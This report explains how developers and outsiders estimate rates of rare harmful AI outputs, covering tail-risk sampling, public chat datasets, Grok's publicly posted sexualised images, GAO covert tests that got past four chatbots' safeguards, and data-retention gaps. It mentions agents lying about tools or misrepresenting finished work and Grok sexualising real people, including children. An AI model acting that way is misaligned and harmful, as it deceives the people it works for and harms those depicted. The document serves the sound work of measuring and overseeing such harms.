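OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Some harms matter at much lower rates. Stratified sampling helps if a classifier can identify the risky conversations, but a model can also respond safely to a dangerous prompt thousands of times and then, by chance, give a harmful answer. A simulation that generates one response per prompt will nearly always miss that answer.

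Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how common such prompts are. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without tricks to get around the models' training. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

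Generating 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, then sampled from that version. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of producing response x to the prompt, and q(x) the unsafe version's. If h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

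(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) corrects for the unsafe version producing harmful responses more often. Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. Each harmful response is 5,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version, so it counts as 1/5,000 of a response. About 250 of 500 responses from the unsafe version would be harmful, and together they would count as 250/5,000, or 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. If the 500 responses came from the original model instead, there would be about a 95% chance that none were harmful.

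In practice the weights vary between responses, and the estimate can be poor if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original sometimes does. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the two models' probabilities and by switching to the original model after the first part of the response. Their estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

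That comparison can't verify the smallest estimates. The reference figures came from 10,000 responses per prompt, and by the rule of three, finding no harm in that many responses shows only that the probability is below 0.03%. For one request, the method estimated a 5 in a trillion probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4, which is far too small for the reference samples to check.

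The method requires the model's weights, which a developer has but outsiders usually don't. It also assumes the grader is right. If the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the original model's harmless responses to a prompt, the estimate will be about 0.1% however safe the model is. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single responses from models that don't reason before they answer.

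### How much does the wording matter?

Even a precise estimate of how often one prompt produces harmful answers is a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest rewording.

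A developer therefore needs to estimate the probability of a harmful response for each prompt in a representative sample. If F is the share of sampled prompts with a probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of sampled prompts exceed it, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will is about 63%.

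Angell and colleagues checked this formula by using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. They split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same question could appear in both groups. Real traffic would be a harder test because new users will ask questions that the developer has never seen.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

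The formula 1 − Fⁿ can't predict a risk higher than any in the sample, because F is then 100% and the formula gives zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such risks by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest in a much larger deployment.

They estimate each query's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it:

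ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line to an n much larger than the number of test queries gives the score that only one query in n should exceed. The assumption that the line is straight comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. For many kinds of data, the upper tail approaches a Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

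Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a one in a million (1 in 10⁶) chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one in 10,000 (1 in 10⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have about a one in 60 chance of producing a harmful response.

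Small errors in the test can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest 0.1% of queries had at least a one in 32,000 chance instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about one in 340. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test, because they use only ten.

They tested the method by generating 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but a forecast that can be wrong by a factor of ten is still a rough guide.

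Most of these tests measured a substitute for harmful output. Jones and colleagues calculated the model's probability of producing a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because they could do this without generating thousands of responses. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so its real probability of giving harmful instructions could be much higher. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated full responses and searched them for a keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could replace these substitutes.

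The total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. Suppose 1,000 people a day send the invented service a dangerous request, and each request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful response. Over 30 days, the expected number of harmful responses is three, and the chance of at least one is 95%. To calculate this, the developer needs to know how many people send such requests and how likely the model is to respond harmfully to each.

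Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a test of 1,000 queries would require extrapolating by a factor of 10,000 to cover a single day's traffic. The same-source assumption would also fail if users tried new wordings after each refusal. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic after release to update the line as riskier queries arrive.

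## What can outsiders estimate without access to the logs?

Only the developer can sample its own logs, so researchers, journalists and regulators usually can't check the rates it publishes or estimate the ones it doesn't. They can instead test models on chats that people have made public, have the developer run their questions on its private data, sample public outputs, or pose as users. The table compares these methods.

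| Route | What outsiders can estimate | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat datasets | Roughly how often a model misbehaves in ordinary chats | How many people misuse it today, or how it behaves as an agent |
| Questions run by the developer | How common a broad kind of use is in real traffic | Whether the labels are right |
| Sampling of public outputs | The share of visible outputs that are harmful | Private use and refused requests |
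| Covert testing | Whether someone can get past the safeguards | How often anyone does |

### Testing new models on old public chats

WildChat is a public dataset of a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. They used the models for free on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and agreed to let their chats be collected and released with identifying details removed.

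The public chats are too old to show how people misuse models now, but outsiders can use them for deployment simulation, in which a new model rewrites the last response in each conversation.

Outsiders can estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it on public conversations, but they can't tell how close the estimates come to the real rates. OpenAI can, because it has the private ChatGPT traffic. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, respond to about 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. A grader checked the responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rates with those in private ChatGPT traffic, using roughly 200,000 conversations or more for each model.

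In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, because the rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000, but it is too imprecise to measure any single harm well. For example, if the invented service had 1,000 harmful conversations a day, the estimate could be anywhere from about 90 to 11,000.

WildChat can also give some idea of which models behave worse. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their real rates. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The WildChat conversations also led GPT-5.1 to show calculator hacking at about its real rate, although people wrote those conversations before the behaviour existed.

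For six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Errors that large can't be typical if 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of 11, so a handful of predictions were probably wrong by factors of more than 100. WildChat contains few long tasks in which such problems could arise. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where people use agents far less than in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so WildChat could be an even worse guide to coding agents.

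In July, Williams and colleagues directly compared public and private prompts. Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The June and July reports cover different sets of models, so their averages aren't comparable. Sheahan and Carroll included o3 and GPT-5, while Williams and colleagues used only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Both reports also tested graders that couldn't see the model's reasoning, which companies usually hide from outsiders. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour such as deception rose from 3.6 to 4.0 in June and from 2.5 to 3.1 in July, though the July difference could be due to chance. The error rose much more for some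 behaviours. In the June test, it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Nobody has checked WildChat against the private traffic of companies other than OpenAI. It may suit OpenAI's models best, since it consists of conversations with earlier ones. However, Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the responses for misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

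This agreement is hard to interpret. Petri tests for serious problems such as undermining oversight, which rarely come up in ordinary chats, so both methods may mostly reflect how good a model is in general. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Even a correct ranking would not show that the estimated rates are right.

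### Chats that people chose to share

Newer collections consist of conversations that users published through share links. *sharetrawl* (2026) had 244,484 conversations by September 2026, from nine services including ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Its maintainers search web archives, code repositories and forums for links, and took about a third of them from an earlier collection called ShareChat. More than 100,000 of the conversations date from 2026, so the collection is far more current than WildChat.

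Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 6.15% of the conversations as harmful, after a cheaper model had screened out those that looked harmless. To check the screen, the maintainers had Opus score 2,000 of the rejected conversations, and it flagged one. At that rate the screen missed about 76 conversations, compared with the 14,998 that Opus flagged. But no person checked Opus's labels, and 84% of the flagged conversations were labelled "misinformation", which is often a matter of judgement. Other classifiers scored individual messages, and their results differed widely. A toxicity classifier flagged 1.7% of nearly 2 million messages, while Meta's Llama Guard flagged 4.8%.

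The 6.15% figure would not estimate the rate in ordinary use even if every label were correct. The maintainers warn that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Suppose users of the invented service publish one in 10,000 harmless conversations and one in 100 harmful ones. Each day they would publish about 1,000 harmless conversations and 10 harmful ones, so the rate among shared conversations would be about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. If people who want help with a crime never publish the conversation, the shared rate for that harm would be zero. Weighting can't correct for this, because nobody knows how likely people are to share each kind of conversation. An automatic screen also removes child-safety material from the collection, so the data can't be used to estimate that harm.

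Users' choices about which chats to share also affect comparisons between services. Opus flagged 10.4% of the shared Grok conversations, 7.3% of Claude's, 4.1% of ChatGPT's and 3.5% of Gemini's. If Grok's users tend to share political arguments and Gemini's users tend to share homework, the rates would differ even if the models behaved identically. Shared chats are better for finding kinds of harm that nobody had listed, or for testing a classifier on realistic text.

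### Asking questions of private data

A developer can share the results of an analysis with outsiders without sharing the conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot with Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, 2026). Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford used conversations from Claude.ai, and METR used sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The samples excluded business customers and programs that use Claude directly.

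The groups wrote questions for Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) and saw only the names, descriptions and sizes of the resulting categories. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. WildChat would have been a poor test of this, because its users lean towards casual and creative requests.

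That difference also caused trouble in the pilot. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over several weeks of trial runs, but outsiders would have needed a privacy review before seeing each new set of results. The outsiders instead tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, where nobody could check them in the same way.

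Anthropic reserved the right to review the work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of its tool, but it had no say over their conclusions, and they are free to publish findings that embarrass it.

Anthropic still decided which results the groups received. It shared most of the categories that described misuse but altered or withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. Anthropic gives the amounts:

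| Study | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

A cluster's description may fit only some of the conversations in it, so we can't conclude that 3% to 4% of conversations involved an attempt to bypass safeguards. Losing a few per cent of the data hardly matters for a study of work or emotions, but it could matter a great deal for a study of misuse. On the invented service, where 0.01% of conversations are harmful, the missing 4% would be 400 times the number of harmful conversations and could include all of them.

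None of the three groups set out to measure misuse, and the method would have been unreliable for a rare kind. A sample of 250,000 conversations from the invented service would contain about 25 harmful ones, but a grader as accurate as the classifier in the earlier examples would flag about 272. A researcher with access to the logs could read all 272 and remove the mistakes, while an outside researcher would see only the total and could easily publish a rate eleven times too high.

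Developers could reduce this problem without exposing anyone's conversations. Their own reviewers could label a random sample from each category, and the developers could then share the grader's precision with outsiders. Developers could also measure the grader's errors by mixing in synthetic conversations with known labels, but the reviewers' labels would be stronger evidence because synthetic conversations may be easier to classify than real ones.

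Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's account of how it drew the sample and ran the analysis, unless evaluators worked inside the company. Anthropic also chose partners it already knew, and it found the pilot slow and expensive, so it has not yet decided how far it can expand the programme.

### Counting Grok's public images

For a few weeks around New Year 2026, outsiders could count harmful outputs from Grok, xAI's chatbot, because its account on xAI's social network X posted them publicly. Users asked the account to undress or sexualise people in real photos, including children, and it posted the results.

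In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts from 31 December to 8 January, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Data from an analytics company showed that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in that period, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find images of women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

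The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, made a separate estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It labelled the sample with the help of AI and multiplied the share of images with each label by the total number posted. The counts in this table come from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The last column adds a 95% interval for sampling error.

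| Category | Images in the sample | CCDH's estimated total | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of adults or children | 12,995 (65%) | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 (0.5%) | 23,338 | About 19,000 to 28,000 |

The lower figure for children is much less precise because it rests on only 101 images. That figure, 23,338, is the middle of the range, not a minimum, although Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. CCDH also counted images of people in revealing clothing such as swimwear, and revealing clothing isn't a legal test for abuse material.

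For the total, labelling errors matter more than sampling. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), CCDH's labelling model had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

If all the model's errors were false flags, a score of 95% would mean a precision of about 90%, and the true share of sexualised images would be 59%. If all its errors were misses, the true share would be 72%. This range is about ten times as wide as the sampling interval, but sexualised images are a majority by CCDH's definition even at the low end. People also checked the images of children by hand, which should have removed most false flags among them but would not have found images that the model missed.

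The newspaper's 41% and CCDH's 65% are compatible because the newspaper counted only images of women and aimed for a conservative figure, while CCDH included men and children. Neither figure measures the share of images made without consent. MLex's headline, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), overstates the evidence, because CCDH's criteria concern what an image shows, not whether the person in it is real or agreed to it.

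Repeated samples can also show whether a safeguard has had an effect. X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it announced that the Grok account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, compares two samples. Around half of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. In the second sample, from 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

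That fall applies only to images posted on X. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, and outsiders can't sample what people make there in private. If some users moved from X to the app, the public rate would overstate the improvement. The public images also exclude requests that Grok refused, so outsiders can't use them to estimate what share of requests were harmful.

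X and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment, so they gave no figures to compare with the estimates. In a public statement, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

This kind of research also depends on whether the platform tolerates it. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images. Regulators have more power. Britain's Ofcom used its legal powers to collect information for an investigation into X over the Grok images, according to its *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. But Ofcom is investigating whether X met its legal duties, which doesn't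 require estimating how common the images were, and it had not reached a decision by October 2026.

### Covert testing

If the outputs are private, outsiders can pose as users. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026. It randomly assigned two of the services to a scenario involving mass casualties and two to one involving economic damage. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards on all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. Each test took less than 12 hours.

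GAO succeeded in all four of its tests, which disproves any claim that these safeguards reliably stop a determined person. But GAO chose the requests and kept going after refusals, so the tests don't measure how often real users get harmful output, which also depends on how many try and how long they persist. Suppose two services have equally weak safeguards, but one in 10,000 users attempts something like this on the first and one in a million on the second. Both would fail GAO's test, although the first would have a hundred times as much harmful output per user.

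The tests can't rank the services either, because they used different scenarios and GAO did not disclose which service gave which result. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests were too few for statistical significance and captured only one point in time.

It is also unclear how much the models added. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the models assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic questioned whether the models offered an advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO had no comparison group working without AI and accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that some of the output was wrong, including a proposed date with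 no event. OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources.

OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and found that it generally refused more often or gave safer answers. This suggests an improvement on those requests, but probably overstates the improvement against a real attacker, who would change approach after each new refusal instead of continuing with a script written for an older model.

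Covert tests could be more useful for measuring how much misuse a developer detects, because the testers already know which conversations are harmful. When GAO ran such tests, it could see how the companies responded to its own accounts. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

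Four test accounts are far too few to estimate sensitivity, the share of misusing accounts that a developer flags. The developer may also flag an account internally without taking any visible action. Outsiders could estimate sensitivity if they ran a few hundred test accounts and the developer later disclosed which ones it had flagged. The estimate would apply to real misuse only if the testers behaved like real attackers. To estimate how common misuse is, outsiders would also need the developer's total number of flags and the share of those flags that were correct.

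## Which conversations are left out, and how much could they change the rate?

Developers have much better data than outsiders, but they can't sample all of their own traffic. Some customers have contracts under which developers store nothing, some users don't let developers study their conversations, and developers delete many conversations within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic say what kinds of conversation their studies leave out but not how much of their traffic these make up, so readers can't work out what share of all traffic the studies could have sampled.

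### What the main studies leave out

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, and the outside researchers who worked with Anthropic in 2026 all relied mainly on consumers' conversations. The table shows what each project covered. The API is the interface that customers' own programs use to send requests to a model.

| Project | Traffic included | Traffic left out |
|---|---|---|
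| OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT | Users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | Temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, OpenAI employees, and conversations with files attached |
| OpenAI's simulation of coding agents | About 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees | All customers, and sessions without a full copy of the code |
| Clio, published results | Claude.ai Free and Pro users | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
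| Clio, safety investigations | Claude.ai users and some customers who buy API access directly from Anthropic | Other API traffic, including trusted organisations with zero data retention |
| Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers | Free, Pro and Max users (for Claude Code, only those who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models) | Team, Enterprise and API customers |

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent "this filtered slice" of traffic. They left out conversations with attachments because their software couldn't process them. Leaving out conversations for technical reasons can distort a rate as much as leaving them out for legal reasons. For example, someone who wants help improving a piece of malware may well upload the code, and the ChatGPT forecasts would miss that conversation.

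### Why conversations are missing

Users exclude some conversations by starting a temporary chat or refusing to let the developer use their data. Some contracts exclude others through zero data retention, under which the developer agrees not to store a customer's prompts and responses. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps a customer's content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs but still lets the customer use features that store data.

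The API logs that OpenAI's staff can read probably also underrepresent businesses outside the United States, because API customers who want OpenAI to store their data in another region, such as Japan or Europe, must first get approval for one of its special retention arrangements.

Short retention also leaves out older conversations. If the invented service kept every conversation for 30 days, it would have 300 million at any time, which is plenty to sample from. But if the developer discovered a fraud that had been running for more than two months, the conversations from the fraud's first month would already be deleted, and the developer could no longer count them.

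A developer may be unable to read stored conversations if they are encrypted and only the customer holds the keys. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and the developer has no logs of those conversations. It also doesn't know how many take place, so it can't calculate what share of all conversations its estimate covers.

Some conversations are left out for reasons other than privacy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. A count of those filters' flags would have shown no bioweapons requests from the contractors, even if they had made some. Anthropic also plans to automate its investigations of misuse by January 2027, but the automation will at first cover only possible cyberattacks, and only on some of its products.

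### Retention rules for the most capable models

By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and responses in its abuse logs for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval for zero data retention. Anthropic has a stricter rule for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required data from these models to be stored for at least 30 days, even when customers use them through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Customers with zero data retention can keep it for other Claude models.

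The stated reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A classifier that checks each request separately could miss the pattern.

Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found the storage rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer. During the rollout, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications.

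OpenAI has a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated checks look for patterns across a customer's interactions, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert. The system is for business and API customers, and zero data retention doesn't apply to individual ChatGPT plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers. It can then store and read the content its classifiers flag if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

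Automated checks still run on conversations that the developer doesn't store. Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers to all traffic and keeps the results even for customers with zero data retention. It may also store those customers' content when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. In its older checks for zero-retention customers, OpenAI assesses each interaction separately. It also adds protections to individual requests when it looks for suspicious cybersecurity activity.

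Coverage therefore depends on what the developer wants to do with the traffic.

| Traffic | Classify each request | Look for patterns across requests | Have staff read a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer conversations in the developer's logs | Yes | Yes | Possible, under privacy limits |
| Business use of Anthropic's Covered Models, with storage | Yes | Yes | Not by default |
| Zero data retention | Yes | No | No |
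| Storage that only the customer can read, with automated monitoring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-weight models on users' own machines | No | No | No |

Storing conversations from business use of Covered Models is not enough by itself to estimate a rate. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations it newly stores under this rule. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example after an automated system flags something, but a count based only on flagged conversations would leave out any harm the system missed.

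### How far could the missing traffic move the rate?

Suppose the invented service's developer can sample only 7 million of its 10 million daily conversations. It measures a harm rate of 0.01% in this part, or 700 harmful conversations a day. For simplicity, assume that the measurement is exact. If h is the unknown rate in the other 30%, the overall rate is

0.7 × 0.01% + 0.3 × h

Without any assumption about the missing conversations, h could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.007%, if none of them is harmful, to 30.007%, if all of them are. Reviewing more of the visible conversations doesn't narrow this range. Higher coverage would narrow it, but even if the developer could sample from 99% of its traffic, the upper limit would be just over 1%, about a hundred times the measured rate.

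Nobody believes that every unseen conversation is harmful, so a more useful approach is to ask how different the missing traffic would have to be to matter. If it is k times as harmful as the visible traffic, h is k × 0.01%, and

overall rate = observed rate × (0.7 + 0.3k)

| k | Overall rate | Harmful conversations a day | Share of the harm that is unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007% | 700 | 0% |
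| 0.5 | 0.0085% | 850 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.010% | 1,000 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.013% | 1,300 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.037% | 3,700 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.307% | 30,700 | 98% |

With k = 10, the overall rate is 3.7 times the measured one. Reviewing 960,000 random conversations would leave an error of 20%. For the missing traffic to change the rate by no more than that, k must be between about 0.33 and 1.67. A developer that reviews such a large sample but knows nothing about k has a precise rate for one part of its service, and its estimate for the whole service may still be far off.

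A single k can also hide large differences within the missing traffic. Suppose 20% of all conversations come from vetted businesses and are harmful a fifth as often as the visible traffic, while another 10% come from people whose conversations are harmful ten times as often. The overall rate is then 0.7 + 0.04 + 1, or 1.74 times the measured one. The smaller group accounts for the increase, so a developer should estimate k separately for each kind of missing traffic where it can.

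Changes in coverage can create false trends. Suppose a developer can see 7 million conversations, 700 of them harmful, and then companies with 2 million of the harmless ones switch to zero data retention. The measured rate rises from 0.010% to 0.014%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Something similar could happen with the Fable models, because Anthropic first required every customer to accept storage and later exempted some. Rates from before and after the exemption would be comparable only for customers whose conversations Anthropic stored throughout.

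### Is the missing traffic more harmful or less?

None of these studies compares harm in stored and unstored traffic, so the evidence on k is indirect.

People who know they are breaking the rules have a reason to avoid leaving records. Some choose which company sees their prompts, as the developer of the biology platform did when it sent a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. A person planning a crime can also download an open-weight model and avoid the model developer's monitoring entirely.

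But a lot of misuse takes place in ordinary accounts. The networks of automated accounts that Anthropic found with Clio were on Claude.ai's consumer plans, as were accounts reselling access to Claude without permission. These cases can't show whether misuse is more common in stored traffic, because investigators are more likely to find misuse where they can look.

Business customers are probably less likely to misuse a model for most purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic approve each customer for zero data retention individually, and large companies often monitor their staff, so an employee has good reason not to write a phishing email on a work account. Anthropic designed its new safeguards with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.

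However, vetting a company doesn't vet everyone who uses its account. Anthropic says some recent misuse involved stolen enterprise credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Many API customers also build products for the public. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, but may know very little about who those users are.

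There is better evidence that how people reach a model matters. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude.ai with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of conversations with many different models. More of the LMSYS conversations tested the models' limits, and one large cluster was titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". These users had no special reason to think they weren't being recorded, so the comparison doesn't give a value for k. But it suggests that a rate measured among one service's consumers can be badly wrong for people who use models in another way.

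How much the missing conversations could change the rate also depends on the harm. A bank's internal coding tool probably adds almost nothing to the number of people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, while a companion app that uses the same API could add a lot. Coding agents may well lie about tools or delete someone's files more often than models in ordinary chats do, because they take many more actions. Leaving out Codex could therefore make OpenAI's ChatGPT figures a poor guide to such behaviour across all its products, even if its coding customers never ask for anything harmful.

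The value of k is probably below one for internal use by large, vetted companies, but it could be well above one for API products with anonymous users and for people who deliberately avoid being recorded.

### How a developer could estimate the difference

The simplest test is to compare how often the same classifier flags stored and unstored requests. This requires only the number of flags and requests, not the text. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for customers with zero data retention, and OpenAI could count the alerts from Private Safety Processing. For both kinds of traffic, the developer should use a classifier that judges each request on its own. If the developer also searched for patterns across stored requests, it would catch more harm there and underestimate k.

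False flags make the comparison difficult. The invented service's classifier flags 0.109% of visible conversations. If the unseen ones were ten times as harmful, it would flag 0.190% of them:

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0019

A tenfold difference in harm would therefore appear as only a 1.7-fold difference in flags. Traffic that is no more harmful than the rest could also produce the same 0.19% if it included more security firms, whose legitimate work sets off the classifier. The flag rate would be almost identical if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18% of harmless conversations in that traffic, instead of 0.1%.

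Counting only the classifier's most confident flags would help. If a stricter threshold caught half of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100,000, it would flag 0.006% of the visible traffic and 0.051% of unseen traffic in which harmful conversations were ten times as common. The ratio between those rates is 8.5, much closer to the true value of 10. The count would still miss harms that the classifier rarely scores highly.

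Under Anthropic's new system, customers' own staff review the flags, so customers could report how many were correct without revealing any conversations. They could also label a random sample of their unflagged traffic to estimate how much the classifier misses. A company may not want to report misuse by its own employees or users, so an independent auditor would need to check some of the labels.

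For some traffic that staff can't read, OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review. If OpenAI drew that sample at random, it could use an automated grader to estimate a rate, but it would still need some human labels to correct the grader's errors.

Child sexual abuse images are an unusual case because OpenAI can already have people review them even for customers with zero data retention. It scans the images that API customers upload and keeps any that its classifier flags for manual review. It could then compare confirmed cases per million uploaded images for customers with and without storage. This would directly estimate k for detected images of this kind, but not for fraud or cyberattacks. Anthropic publishes counts of its reports, including 12,614 from January to June 2026 that came from matching files against known abuse images. Outsiders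 can't make the same comparison with these counts because Anthropic doesn't divide them by retention arrangement or publish the number of uploads.

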